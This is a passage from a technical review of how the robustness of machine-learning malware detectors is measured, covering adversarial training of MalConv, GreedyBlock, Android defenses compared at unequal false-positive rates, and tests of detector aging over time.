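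Even the larger certificates cover much smaller changes than attackers can make by appending whole sections to a file. At a deletion probability of 99.5%, the median certified radius was 0.06% of the file's size. The certificate is more relevant to small edits that defeat hand-written detection rules. In a sample of VTFeed files, 83% of matches with one widely used set of rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

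A detector may resist larger changes than it can certify. *RS-Del* tested six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and four of them produced files well outside the certified distance. Attacks succeeded less often against the randomized detector than against ordinary MalConv for four of the six. For an attack that replaces and moves program instructions, the success rate was 20 percentage points lower.

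## Adversarial training of a raw-byte detector, measured at 0.1% false positives

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, so researchers can judge it only by attacking the trained detector and counting the attacks that succeed. It is also very slow for detectors that read raw bytes, because each altered training file normally has to remain a working program, and producing one can take more than an hour. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, made it practical for one such detector, MalConv. They reported TPRs at an FPR of 0.1% throughout, which makes it unusually easy to see how much detection the defense sacrifices.

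MalConv reads up to about two million bytes of a program. It turns each byte into eight numbers, slides a set of learned filters along the file, and keeps only each filter's strongest response, wherever in the file it occurs. A final layer combines these responses into a score. MalConv can therefore recognize a telltale stretch of code anywhere in a program, but bytes that an attacker adds at the end can count as much as the program's real code.

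The data come from VTFeed, a collection of 278,316 Windows programs from about two weeks of VirusTotal submissions, all first seen in 2020. The test partition has 13,906 malicious and 13,926 harmless files. Lucas and colleagues started from a MalConv model with a TPR of 96.1% at an FPR of 0.1% and tried to harden it against three attacks:

- IPR (in-place replacement) rewrites a program's instructions in equivalent forms without making the file larger.
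- Disp (displacement) moves code to another part of the file and fills the gap with instructions that have no effect.
- Kreuk, named after one of its inventors, appends bytes that never run.

In all three attacks, the attacker knows everything about the model. Disp and Kreuk also have a budget that limits how much the file may grow, which was 1%, 3% or 5% in these tests.

### Scoring the attacks

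Lucas and colleagues used the same 100 malicious test files for every attack. All were under 512 KB, none had compressed or encrypted code, and the original model flagged all of them at its 0.1% false-positive threshold. For each hardened model, they recalculated this threshold using the harmless test files and counted an attack as successful if it lowered a file's score below the threshold. They ran each attack five times and averaged the results. Against the original model, Disp succeeded 90% of the time, Kreuk 84% and IPR 26%, averaged over budgets.

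These rates are not quite the ASR defined earlier, which covers only malware that the detector flags before alteration. The original model flags all 100 unaltered files, but a hardened model may miss some of them. Those files would count as successful attacks even though the attacker did not need to change anything.

### Masking random bytes

A defense that takes less compute than adversarial training is to hide a random quarter of a program's instruction bytes from MalConv, so that an attack cannot rely on any particular byte. When Lucas and colleagues tried this masking, the success rate of Disp attacks fell from 86% to 65%, but the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 96% to 56%. In earlier experiments on other files, the researchers had measured accuracy, which masking lowered only slightly.

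Detection under attack is therefore about 13% without masking and 20% with it. Masking gains the operator about 6 points on malware altered by Disp and loses 40 on all other malware, so it improves overall detection only if more than about 87% of the malware the operator sees has been through a Disp attack. That share is implausibly high for ordinary malware. If the 65% includes files that the masked detector missed anyway, detection under attack with masking could be as high as 34%, and the break-even share would be about two thirds, which is still implausibly high.

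### How hardening can move the threshold

Lucas and colleagues trained the detector in batches of eight files, four ordinary and four altered. Training with Kreuk alterations of up to 1% of the file size cut the success rate of Kreuk attacks from 84% to 30%. When they added larger alterations of 3% and 5%, the TPR fell from 96% to 17%, and each of the three attacks succeeded 94% of the time, up from 26% for IPR.

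The reason is that a threshold for a fixed FPR depends on the harmless files. On this test set, an FPR of 0.1% allows 14 false alarms, so the threshold has to sit at about the 14th-highest harmless score. If training raises the highest harmless scores, the threshold must rise with them. Here is an invented example with two password stealers:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for an FPR of 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
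| First stealer, unaltered | 0.99 (flagged) | 0.99 (flagged) |
| Most an attack can lower its score | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| First stealer after the attack | 0.69 (flagged) | 0.89 (missed) |
| Second stealer, unaltered | 0.90 (flagged) | 0.90 (missed) |

After training, an attack moves the first stealer's score only a third as far. But the stealer's margin above the threshold has shrunk from 0.39 to 0.04, so even the weaker attack pushes the score below the threshold. The detector misses the second stealer even without an attack. At the old threshold of 0.60, it would flag both stealers even under attack, which would make the defense look successful, but the FPR would no longer be 0.1%.

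Lucas and colleagues give the same explanation for their result, that losing ordinary detection made it easier for attackers to get under the threshold. They don't publish the thresholds or the scores, so it is unclear how much of the change came from harmless files scoring higher and how much from malicious files scoring lower, either of which would narrow the gap. Some of the 94% probably required no attack. A model that catches 17% of malware is likely to miss most of the 100 files even unmodified, which would also explain why three very different attacks had the same success rate.

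Large alterations are not always this harmful. When Lucas and colleagues trained on Disp attacks, including the larger budgets lowered the TPR only from 95.5% to 95.0%. They suggest that smaller alterations do less damage because the altered files stay closer to ordinary ones. The type of alteration also seems to matter, since Disp can insert only valid instructions while Kreuk can append any bytes. The same problem appeared with Greedy, a training method that overwrites bytes anywhere in a file with misleading values and doesn't try to keep the program working. Raising its budget above 1% reduced ordinary detection and made attacks more successful.

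### Longer training recovers ordinary detection

A pass through the training data took 55,000 batches. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% at three points during training. The TPR before hardening was 96.1%. The IPR and Disp rows are averages over several versions of the training.

| Attacks used in training | 10,000 batches | 25,000 batches | 55,000 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPR | 92.4% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
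| Disp | 89.8% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Kreuk, 1% budget | 84.4% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| All three | 83.8% | 89.1% | 91.2% |

The detector became resistant to attack much faster than it recovered its ability to detect unaltered malware. Training on Disp cut the success rate of Disp attacks from 90% to 21% in the first 10,000 batches, and the remaining 45,000 lowered it only to 14%. Over those 45,000 batches, the share of unaltered malware the detector missed fell from 10.2% to 5.2%. Someone watching only the attack success rate could reasonably have stopped early and deployed a detector that missed nearly twice as much unaltered malware.

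The model trained on all three attacks had a TPR of 91.2%. Disp succeeded against it 14% of the time, IPR 13% and Kreuk 21%. Training only on Disp or only on IPR reduced that attack's success rate further, to as low as 5% for Disp, but left the detector vulnerable to other attacks. Kreuk attacks still succeeded 65% of the time, on average, against models trained only on Disp. The combined model resisted Kreuk attacks better than even the model trained only on Kreuk, where they succeeded 30% of the time.

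The combined model's TPR was still rising when training ended, so some of the remaining loss of five points may reflect unfinished training. Lucas and colleagues stopped after one pass because training took so much computation and the gains were getting smaller. At the speed of the original IPR attack, a single pass would have taken 31 years of computation. They sped up the attack code, limited the attacks used in training to a few rounds of changes instead of the 200 allowed in testing, and spread the work over more than 140 processes on 13 servers. A pass then took between one and ten days. Training on random versions of Disp reduced the success rate of real Disp attacks only to 78%, compared with 13% for training on alterations chosen to mislead the model.

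### GreedyBlock

A year later, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presented a method from the same group that avoided most of this computation. The method started from Greedy, which is fast because the altered files don't have to run. Training on Greedy in its original form was a poor defense. After a full pass, the TPR was 86% and Disp attacks still succeeded 67% of the time.

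The new version, GreedyBlock, changes one to five contiguous blocks of bytes in a file instead of scattered bytes, which is closer to what Disp and Kreuk do. It alters one file per batch instead of half the batch, so unaltered files have more influence on the model. It also uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input and network during training so that the model can't depend on a few bytes. Training runs for up to three passes over the data.

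The best GreedyBlock model had a TPR of 96% at an FPR of 0.1%, the same as the original model to the nearest percentage point. The strongest of the seven attacks (IPR, plus Disp and Kreuk at three budgets each) succeeded against it 17% of the time, compared with 99% against the original. Hardening a raw-byte detector therefore doesn't have to noticeably reduce ordinary detection, at least on this test set.

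Lucas and colleagues trained GreedyBlock with 125 combinations of settings and saved each model after one, two and three passes, which gave 375 models. Of these, 129 had a TPR below 80% at an FPR of 0.1%. The best model took under 11 days of computation to train, compared with an estimated 173 days for the model trained on all three attacks. The 11 days don't include training the other candidates, and attacking all 375 models took several months.

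To shorten that search, Lucas and colleagues looked for quick measurements that would predict how well a model resists attack. They used a selection procedure to choose from candidates that included the model's 0.1% threshold, its TPR and its resistance to the fast Kreuk attack. In one experiment, the procedure chose the threshold as a predictor of IPR success, Disp success and overall robustness. Predictions based on all the chosen measurements correlated at 0.92 with the robustness measured by real attacks across 294 models. This fits the explanation that a model's threshold affects how easily attackers can get a score below it, although the paper does not separate the threshold's contribution from that of the other measurements.

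### Detection under attack for each model

The 2024 paper compares the best GreedyBlock model with the most robust 2023 model from each kind of training. The last column is the clean TPR multiplied by one minus the success rate of the strongest attack.

| Training | Clean TPR | Strongest attack | Success rate | Detection under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 96% | Disp, 5% | 99% | 1% |
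| IPR | 96% | Kreuk, 5% | 94% | 6% |
| Disp | 93% | Kreuk, 5% | 71% | 27% |
| Kreuk | 87% | Disp, 5% | 80% | 17% |
| IPR, Disp and Kreuk | 91% | Kreuk, 5% | 33% | 61% |
| Greedy | 76% | Disp, 5% | 79% | 16% |
| GreedyBlock | 96% | Kreuk, 5% | 17% | 80% |

The IPR row shows why one attack is not enough. The model in that row kept its full TPR and cut IPR's success rate to 7%, but an attacker who switches to Kreuk gets 94% of the files past it.

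A hardened model may have missed some of the 100 files before the attack, so multiplying by its own TPR can count the same miss twice. Using the original model's 96% TPR in every row instead raises the Greedy figure from 16% to 20% and changes the others by less. Each row shows the most robust saved version of that model, which is not always the one with the best ordinary detection. The Greedy model's TPR is 76% in its row but was 86% after a full pass, and the Kreuk model's is 87% but reached 90%.

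The combined model detects 5 percentage points less ordinary malware than the original, but 60 points more under the strongest attack. This trade is worthwhile for an operator once about 8% of malware has gone through such an attack, compared with 87% for masking. GreedyBlock has the same clean TPR as the original, so it has no such threshold.

An attacker can also try several attacks on the same file and keep whichever works. The published rates don't show how often the attacks succeed on the same files, but they limit the combined success rate. If every file that evades detection with a small budget also does so with a larger one, then between 17% and 43% of the files can get past GreedyBlock by at least one of the three attacks. The lower limit is the rate for Kreuk alone (17%), and the upper limit adds the rates for IPR (10%) and Disp (16%). Detection under attack would then be between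 55% and 80%. For the combined model, the same calculation gives 30% to 61%.

### Fourteen harmless files and a hundred malicious ones

All these thresholds were set on the test partition, which an operator could not do because it requires the labels of future files. The test partition is also small for estimating an FPR near 0.1%. With 14 false alarms among 13,926 harmless files, the 95% interval for the true FPR runs from 0.055% to 0.17%. At the company with a million files a day, that is about 550 to 1,700 false alarms a day. Nguyen and colleagues' rule of thumb, at least 100 expected false alarms, would require about seven times as many harmless files.

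The TPR at a given threshold is precise because it is measured on 13,906 malicious files. But neither paper reports the hardened models' TPRs at any other FPR, so readers can't tell whether detection would drop steeply or hardly change if the threshold were tightened to give an FPR just below 0.1%.

The attack results depend on 100 files. Running an attack five times on each file averages out luck in the attack, but does nothing about luck in which files were chosen. These are 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the two best models, treating each rate as a count out of 100 and leaving aside the uncertainty in the threshold:

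| | Success of strongest attack | Detection under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GreedyBlock | 17% (10% to 26%) | 80% (71% to 86%) |
| IPR, Disp and Kreuk | 33% (24% to 43%) | 61% (52% to 69%) |

Lucas and colleagues picked the GreedyBlock model as the most robust of 375, using the same 100 files on which they report its robustness. This favors models that were lucky on those files. A 16-point gap in attack success rates would be unlikely to arise by chance if each model had been a single attempt, but selection makes it more likely. For instance, if attacks had a true success rate of 22% against each of ten models, and the measurement errors were independent, the lowest measured rate would be about 16% on average. All the models faced the same files, so their errors are probably correlated and the bias smaller. The bias is unlikely to account for the whole improvement over the original model, against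 which the strongest attack almost always succeeded, but it could account for part of the lead over the combined model.

Attacking the chosen model again on fresh files would remove the bias. The test partition had enough, with 8,576 malicious files suitable for these attacks. At the average times Lucas and colleagues report, running IPR and the three versions of Disp on 1,000 new files would take about 2.4 million seconds of computation, or roughly five hours across 140 processes like those of the 2023 study. With 1,000 files, the interval for a 17% success rate would narrow to about 15–19%.

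A second network, AvastNet, which reads only the first 512 KB of a file, provides some supporting evidence. In the results table, the best GreedyBlock version has a TPR of 96% and the strongest attack succeeds 12% of the time, which gives 84% detection under attack. The text instead reports a robustness of 0.71, which would mean a 29% attack success rate and 68% detection under attack. The paper does not explain the difference. Either result is a large improvement, since some attacks on the original AvastNet always succeeded. However, AvastNet was trained on the same VTFeed collection, so it provides little evidence about other data.

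### Two weeks of 2020

VTFeed was split at random, so the test files come from the same two weeks as the training files. A quarter of the malware belongs to one family, VirLock, and the dataset excludes any file that 1 to 39 antivirus products detected. These three properties make ordinary detection easier than it would be in practice.

At a strict threshold, new kinds of harmless software may be an even bigger problem. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) trained MalConv without hardening on a collection of 184,103 Windows programs. When the harmless test programs came from familiar build tools, the TPR was 99.92% at an FPR of 0.1%. Canale then held out all the harmless programs built with one set of Microsoft tools for testing. The TPR was zero at every target FPR of 1% or lower, although the ROC AUC was still 0.958. MalConv scored 18% of these harmless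 programs above 0.999, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also missed the malware.

The threshold moves as it did in the Kreuk experiment, but because of unfamiliar harmless files rather than adversarial training. The test is extreme because all the harmless files came from the unfamiliar tools. Still, at a threshold of 0.999, an operator would use up the whole 0.1% false-positive allowance if only 0.6% of harmless files came from such tools. Boosted trees that use structural features of the file instead of raw bytes had a TPR of 99.2% on the same test, so the problem lies at least partly in what MalConv learns from raw bytes. It is unknown whether GreedyBlock makes the problem better or worse.

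### Replication and other attacks

No independent group appears to have replicated the GreedyBlock result by late 2026. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) left adversarial training out of *EXE-Bench*, their benchmark of 30 Windows detectors, which was the most obvious place for a replication. They say that even the fastest published method took 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, and that the attack code was unreleased or incomplete, which made exact reproduction "impractical". GreedyBlock needs no working attacks for training, and Lucas and colleagues released code with the 2024 paper, so retraining the model should be easier than repeating the robustness test. Data access is another obstacle. *RS-Del* reports that VTFeed's terms of use prohibited the researchers from loading the files onto their computing cluster.

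Ponte and colleagues tested an unhardened MalConv, trained on files from EMBER2017 with a threshold set for an FPR of 1%. Its F1 score was 0.99 on test files from the same collection and 0.52 on files dated 2019 to 2022. On a robustness scale from 0 to 1, which averages the detection rate over attacks of increasing size, MalConv scored 0.18 and boosted trees with EMBER features scored 0.80. An operator choosing a detector should therefore compare a hardened MalConv with an unhardened tree model as well as with an unhardened MalConv. The published results don't allow the comparison with the tree model, because the two groups used different attacks, data and thresholds.

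Some of the attacks in *EXE-Bench* insert megabytes of content, often copied from harmless programs. The attacks on GreedyBlock could enlarge a file by at most 5%, or 25 KB for a 500 KB program. Raising the size budget from 1% to 5% increased the success rate of the Kreuk attack from 8% to 17% against GreedyBlock, and from 9% to 33% against the combined model. Real attackers have little reason to stop at 5%, and neither paper tests these models beyond that limit.

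Attacks of a kind absent from training are a further gap. In 2023, Lucas and colleagues tested the combined model against one set of these, made with a tool that renames, adds and extends sections of a program. The model still detected 49% of the 100 files, more than the original model's 23% but well below the 67% it detected under the strongest attack related to its training. The tool sometimes breaks programs, so the true detection rate on working malware may be somewhat higher. For GreedyBlock, the only comparable test changed between one and five bytes per file. None of the 214 attempts succeeded, but only one had succeeded against the original model. MalGuise, a newer attack that *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) uses against detectors that convert programs to images, would be a harder test.

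## Android defenses compared at unequal false-positive rates

Lucas and colleagues reset every hardened model's threshold to give an FPR of 0.1%. Several studies of other detectors, mostly for Android, have left each model at its own threshold. The models then differ both in how many harmless apps they flag and in how well they resist attack, so a defense can rank better on attack success rate because it raises more false alarms.

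### Eight detectors and one strong attack

The clearest case is a May 2025 re-evaluation, *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, in which Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked eight neural-network detectors. They used MalScan, a collection of 11,583 malicious and 11,613 harmless Android apps from 2011 to 2018, and split the apps at random, not by date. Each detector takes as input 10,000 yes-or-no features of an app, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls.

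One of the eight is an undefended network. AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA add adversarial training, the first with one kind of attack and the second with a mixture. KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN add a second detector for signs that someone has altered the app. PAD-SMA also has a second detector and applies adversarial training to both.

The attacker knows everything about the model, including any second detector. The new attack, σ-binary, first treats each feature as a number between 0 and 1 and searches for a small set of changes that would get the app past the detector. It then rounds the changed features to 0 or 1, starting with the largest change, and stops as soon as the app evades detection. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi applied it to the features of 3,104 malicious apps, not to the apps themselves, so some changes may be hard to make in a working app.

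| Detector | FPR | False alarms per 10,000 harmless apps | ASR, up to 10 changes | ASR, up to 50 changes | ASR, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.13% | 313 | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA | 4.28% | 428 | 91.2% | 100% | 100% |
| KDE | 5.53% | 553 | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DNN+ | 6.22% | 622 | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 6.45% | 645 | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.61% | 961 | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% |
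| PAD-SMA | 10.43% | 1,043 | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% |
| ICNN | 10.63% | 1,063 | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |

All of the defenses do poorly in the last column. Earlier tests of PAD-SMA found accuracy above 83% against 15 attacks with no limit on changes, but σ-binary got 95% of the malware past it.

When attacks are limited to ten changes, the three adversarially trained models look far more robust than the rest, but they also raise between two and three and a half times as many false alarms as the undefended network. Most of this increase doesn't show up in accuracy. AT-rFGSM has an accuracy of 96.2%, only about a point below the undefended network's 97.4%, because half of the test apps are malicious and AT-rFGSM misses fewer of them. If one app in a hundred were malicious, only about 9% of AT-MaxMA's alarms would be for malicious apps.

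Jafari and Shameli-Sendi report these FPRs and warn that PAD-SMA's robustness comes with more false alarms. They don't reset the thresholds to a common FPR.

### The same gain from an undefended model

Lowering a detector's threshold also makes the detector harder to evade. Suppose an undefended model gives five malicious apps scores of 0.97, 0.91, 0.84, 0.76 and 0.65, and an attacker limited to ten changes can lower any score by 0.30. These numbers and the false-alarm counts below are invented.

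| Threshold | False alarms per 10,000 harmless apps | Flagged before the attack | Flagged after the attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 300 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 60% |
| 0.40 | 1,000 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20% |

The attack success rate (ASR) falls by two thirds without any retraining, because the operator has accepted 700 more false alarms. At the extreme, a detector that flags every app has an ASR of zero.

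Adversarial training can have the same effect at an unchanged threshold because it can also raise the scores of harmless apps. Resetting the threshold to restore the old FPR can then cancel much of the gain, as it did when MalConv was trained on large Kreuk alterations.

A lower threshold helps only against an attacker who can make limited changes, because one who can push every score close to zero will evade any threshold with a usable false-positive rate.

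### Apps set aside as suspicious

For the detectors with two parts, the FPR also depends on what the system does when the main network classifies an app as harmless but the second detector flags it. The system can treat the app as malicious, which Jafari and Shameli-Sendi call "conservative" mode, or set it aside for further analysis, which they call "deferred" mode. The table above uses the conservative FPRs. In deferred mode, PAD-SMA's FPR is 7.86% and ICNN's is 3.24%, or 786 and 324 false alarms per 10,000 harmless apps that receive a verdict.

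ICNN's two false-positive rates, 3.24% and 10.63%, come from the same model and the same decisions. The published percentages fit a test set with about 3,040 harmless apps, of which ICNN flagged 91 and set aside 232 for further analysis. Per 10,000 harmless apps, it would flag about 300 and set aside 763. The lower rate excludes the set-aside apps from both the false positives and the total, while the higher rate counts them as false positives. ICNN also set aside about 82 malicious apps, so nearly three quarters of the apps awaiting further analysis were harmless.

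Blocking those 763 apps interrupts their users, and examining each one takes an analyst as long as any other alarm. Letting them through would avoid both problems, but it would also let through the altered malware that the second detector is meant to stop.

When attackers did not know about PAD-SMA's second detector, the σ-binary attack succeeded only 3.3% of the time. The main network passed all the altered apps, and the second detector set aside 96.7% of them. If those apps count as caught, the harmless apps set aside must count as false alarms, so the FPR that belongs with the 3.3% is 10.43%, not 7.86%.

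### Pairs with nearly equal rates

The published results don't allow all eight detectors to be compared at one FPR, but some happen to have nearly equal FPRs.

DNN+ and AT-rFGSM differ by only about seven false alarms on the whole test set, but with up to ten changes, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against DNN+ and 51% against AT-rFGSM. Near an FPR of 10%, the success rates were 95% for ICNN, 36% for PAD-SMA and 23% for AT-MaxMA. Multiplying the share of attacks that failed by clean TPR gives detection rates under attack of about 5%, 63% and 76%. Extra false alarms alone therefore can't explain the effect of adversarial training, at least against small changes.

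AT-MaxMA's lead over PAD-SMA at 10 and 50 changes would also hold at equal FPRs. AT-MaxMA has the lower FPR, and lowering its threshold to match PAD-SMA's FPR could only help it catch more altered malware. With unlimited changes, PAD-SMA is ahead by two points but raises 82 more false alarms per 10,000 harmless apps, so that order might reverse at equal FPRs.

It is much harder to say how much AT-MaxMA improves on AT-rFGSM, or AT-rFGSM on the undefended network, because the more robust model in each pair also has the higher FPR. The comparison lacks a control in which the undefended network's threshold is lowered until it flags 10% of harmless apps. DNN+ and ICNN are imperfect substitutes because their extra alarms come from a second detector that the attacker can target separately. The code is public, so someone could run this control.

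Two models with equal FPRs can also detect different malware, so *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* attacks only files that every model under comparison detects. None of these pairs includes a result at an FPR of 0.1%. AT-MaxMA would have to eliminate 99% of its false positives to reach that rate, and nobody has published how much malware it would still detect.

### The same training method on Windows in 2018

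AT-rFGSM comes from SLEIPNIR, a framework for training detectors on altered malware. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) tested it on Windows programs, using 22,761 features that record which Windows functions a program calls. The attacker could add functions but not remove any. The test set had 3,800 malicious and 3,800 harmless files.

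They trained one ordinary network and five others, each hardened with a different method of altering the malware. rFGSM follows the model's gradient and then rounds each feature to 0 or 1 at random. dFGSM rounds at a fixed cut-off, while BGA and BCA switch features on directly. The fifth method came from earlier work by Grosse and colleagues. The last column below gives each model's detection rate under whichever of the five attacks worked best against it.

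| Training | FPR | False alarms per 10,000 harmless files | Clean TPR | Detection under strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.2% | 820 | 91.9% | 0.3% |
| dFGSM | 9.6% | 960 | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| rFGSM | 11.8% | 1,180 | 94.3% | 65.0% |
| BGA | 8.2% | 820 | 92.4% | 31.6% |
| BCA | 9.1% | 910 | 92.4% | 0.5% |
| Grosse and colleagues' method | 4.3% | 430 | 86.0% | 30.7% |

The most robust model also has the highest FPR. rFGSM training added 3.6 percentage points to the FPR here and 3.3 in the Android study seven years later. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that the FPR rises because the altered malware looks more like harmless programs.

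The BGA model and the ordinary network can also be compared directly, because their FPRs are the same to within about a point of sampling error. Under the strongest attack, the BGA model detects 32% of malware while the ordinary network detects almost none, and this gain can't come from extra alarms. The rFGSM model detects 65% but raises 360 more false alarms per 10,000 harmless files than the BGA model, so some of its further gain might disappear at an equal FPR.

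Grosse and colleagues' method nearly matches BGA under attack with about half as many false alarms, although it looks mediocre if one reads only the last column. Lowering its threshold to reach the same 8.2% FPR could only raise its detection, so it might well be the better of the two.

### Ensembles that change and ensembles that vote

A moving target defense uses several models and changes them, or changes which one classifies an input, so that an attacker can't prepare for a fixed detector. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested four such defenses on two Android datasets and the SLEIPNIR data. It compared them with voting ensembles, including one with a veto rule, which flags an item if any of its models does.

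Veto voting often looked like the strongest defense. On the Windows data, malware altered to fool stand-in models never evaded it but evaded other defenses up to 42% of the time. On one Android dataset, an attacker who could only query the detector succeeded about 20% of the time against veto voting, compared with an average of 72% across all the defenses.

The veto rule makes a high FPR likely. If *k* models each have an FPR of *p* and make unrelated mistakes, the ensemble's FPR is

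$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If four models each have a 2% false-positive rate and make independent errors, an ensemble that flags an app when any of them does would have a 7.8% false-positive rate. To keep the ensemble at 2%, each model would have to run at about 0.5%, where it would miss more malware and be easier to evade. Models that make the same mistakes would add fewer false alarms, but an attacker could also fool them together more easily.

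Rashid and Such report that veto voting had a much higher false-positive rate (FPR) than most of the other defenses, and that such a detector would be unsuitable for real use. Morphence, a moving target defense that was evaded only about 1% of the time in the same Windows test, also had a raised FPR. Rashid and Such give the rates only in a chart and did not repeat the attacks at a common FPR, so it is unclear how much of veto voting's advantage would remain at equal rates.

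### When adversarial training works

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024, since revised), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained more than 1,000 Android detectors to find out when adversarial training works. They varied the data, the features, the model type and how they altered malware for training. They then attacked the detectors with PK-Greedy, which uses knowledge of the model, and EvadeDroid, which can only query it. Both attacks produce changes feasible in real apps.

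Deep networks mostly kept their F1 score on unaltered apps, but a linear model's fell from 86.1% to 72.6% when the training attack could change up to 100 features. Compact feature sets tended to improve robustness. Among 20 networks hardened at different attack strengths, 18 kept a robust accuracy above 50% against PK-Greedy when they used 379 features, compared with 12 when they used a much larger, sparser set.

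Contrary to common assumptions, training on alterations that fooled the model with high confidence was often no better than training on weaker ones. Training on feasible alterations preserved ordinary performance, but with the larger feature set, the robustness gained often did not carry over to a different attack. Small changes in settings could also have large effects. For example, one decision tree's robust accuracy dropped from 58% to 19% when the training attack could change 55 features instead of 50.

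These findings are about F1 and robust accuracy, not detection at a fixed FPR. About 10% of the apps are malicious, which is more realistic than an even split, but an F1 score still doesn't determine the FPR. The linear model's drop could have come about in very different ways, two of which are shown here:

| | Before: TPR | Before: FPR | After: TPR | After: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly lost detection | 80% | 0.65% | 60% | 0.59% |
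| Only more false alarms | 95% | 2.9% | 95% | 7.4% |

Both rows have an F1 of 86.1% before hardening and 72.6% after. Some of the added robustness in the second row could come from flagging more apps overall, both benign and malicious.

An undefended model already resists some attacks when the attacker can make only a few changes, so Bostani and colleagues argue for discounting that baseline robustness before crediting the training. But they measure the baseline at the undefended model's own FPR. If training raises the FPR, the corrected robustness gain still includes the effect of the extra false alarms.

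### Comparability and the supply of harmless apps

One reason to report accuracy and F1 is that earlier papers used them. Researchers re-testing a published defense may also want to keep its developers' configuration. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi kept a rule from earlier work that sets the second detector's cut-off at the most suspicious 5% of validation examples. New thresholds would have made their results harder to compare with earlier ones.

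The test set also had too few harmless apps to measure a strict FPR precisely. It had about 3,040, so an FPR of 0.1% means about three apps wrongly flagged. If three are flagged, the 95% interval for the FPR runs from 0.02% to 0.29%. Rashid and Such describe the shortage of public, up-to-date datasets as a well-known problem.

This is a good reason not to report a TPR at 0.1% FPR from such a small test, but the detectors could still be matched at a higher rate. The undefended Android network's FPR of 3.13% is based on 95 false alarms, enough to estimate it to within about a fifth of its value. The other seven detectors could have run at that rate too, with accuracy and F1 also reported for comparison with older papers. This would require rerunning the attacks at the new thresholds.

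Some of the shortage of harmless apps is also avoidable. One of Rashid and Such's Android datasets had 123,453 harmless apps, but they used only 5,560, to match the number of malicious ones. The remaining 117,893 would have produced about 118 false alarms at an FPR of 0.1%, enough to satisfy Nguyen and colleagues' rule of thumb. Bostani and colleagues kept far more harmless apps, roughly 45,000 and 96,000 in their two test sets, which is enough for at least a rough estimate at 0.1%.

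A simpler remedy is to cap the FPR before measuring robustness. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) report in *DeepTrust* that the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition, which took entries until April 2025, required entries to keep their FPR below 1%. Their winning detector passes each app through a sequence of differently trained networks until one meets a condition for deciding alone. They report that it beat the next-best entry by up to 266% under attacks on the features, while also detecting the most unaltered malware.

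Under a 1% cap on false positives, one defense could still run at 0.2% and another at 0.9%, but neither could gain robustness by raising hundreds of extra false alarms per 10,000 harmless apps. All eight of Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's detectors, including the undefended one, exceeded that cap on MalScan at their published thresholds.

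## Robustness and aging together: Windows malware month by month

Attackers alter existing malware to get past a deployed detector, while new malware and new ordinary software gradually replace the kinds of files it learned from. Most of the experiments so far measured only one of these changes. A 2026 study of Windows malware measured both, using rules from Android research for testing detectors over time.

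### Three rules for a test over time

Published F1 scores for Android malware detectors reach 0.99. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that unrealistic test data inflate such scores, and they set three rules for a fair test:

1. Every app in the training set is older than every app in the test set.
2. The malicious and harmless apps in each test period both date from that period.
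3. The share of malware in the test set is close to the share in real use.

The first rule is the temporal split that EMBER2024 also uses. Under a dataset that breaks the second rule, such as one where all the malware dates from 2014 and all the harmless apps from 2016, a detector can separate the two just by looking for Android functions that did not exist in 2014. Estimates of the share of Android apps that are malicious ranged from 6% to 19%, and Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10% for the third rule.

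They also proposed a single number for how well a detector holds up, the area under time (AUT):

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k+1)+f(k)}{2}$$

Here *f*(*k*) is the detector's score in test period *k*, usually its F1, and *N* is the number of periods. F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months give an AUT of 0.7.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury and colleagues trained published detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, without retraining. In an extended version, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) doubled the data and continued the test to the end of 2018. The table compares the AUT with the F1 from cross-validation, which mixes apps from all the years.

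| Detector | Apps | Test years | F1, years mixed | AUT, years in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 129,728 | 2015–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 129,728 | 2015–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin | 259,230 | 2015–2018 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 259,230 | 2015–2018 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

MaMaDroid fell furthest. Its original paper had reported an F1 of up to 0.99, in a test where 86% of the apps were malicious.

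Windows detectors seem to age more slowly. Kan and colleagues trained boosted trees on the first three months of EMBER2017 and tested them on the remaining 21 months of EMBER2017 and EMBER2018, obtaining an AUT of 0.80. F1 dropped after January 2018, but that is also when the EMBER2018 data begins, and its makers had selected harder malware. The drop therefore reflects both aging and a change in how the files were chosen.

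### False alarms that an F1 score hides

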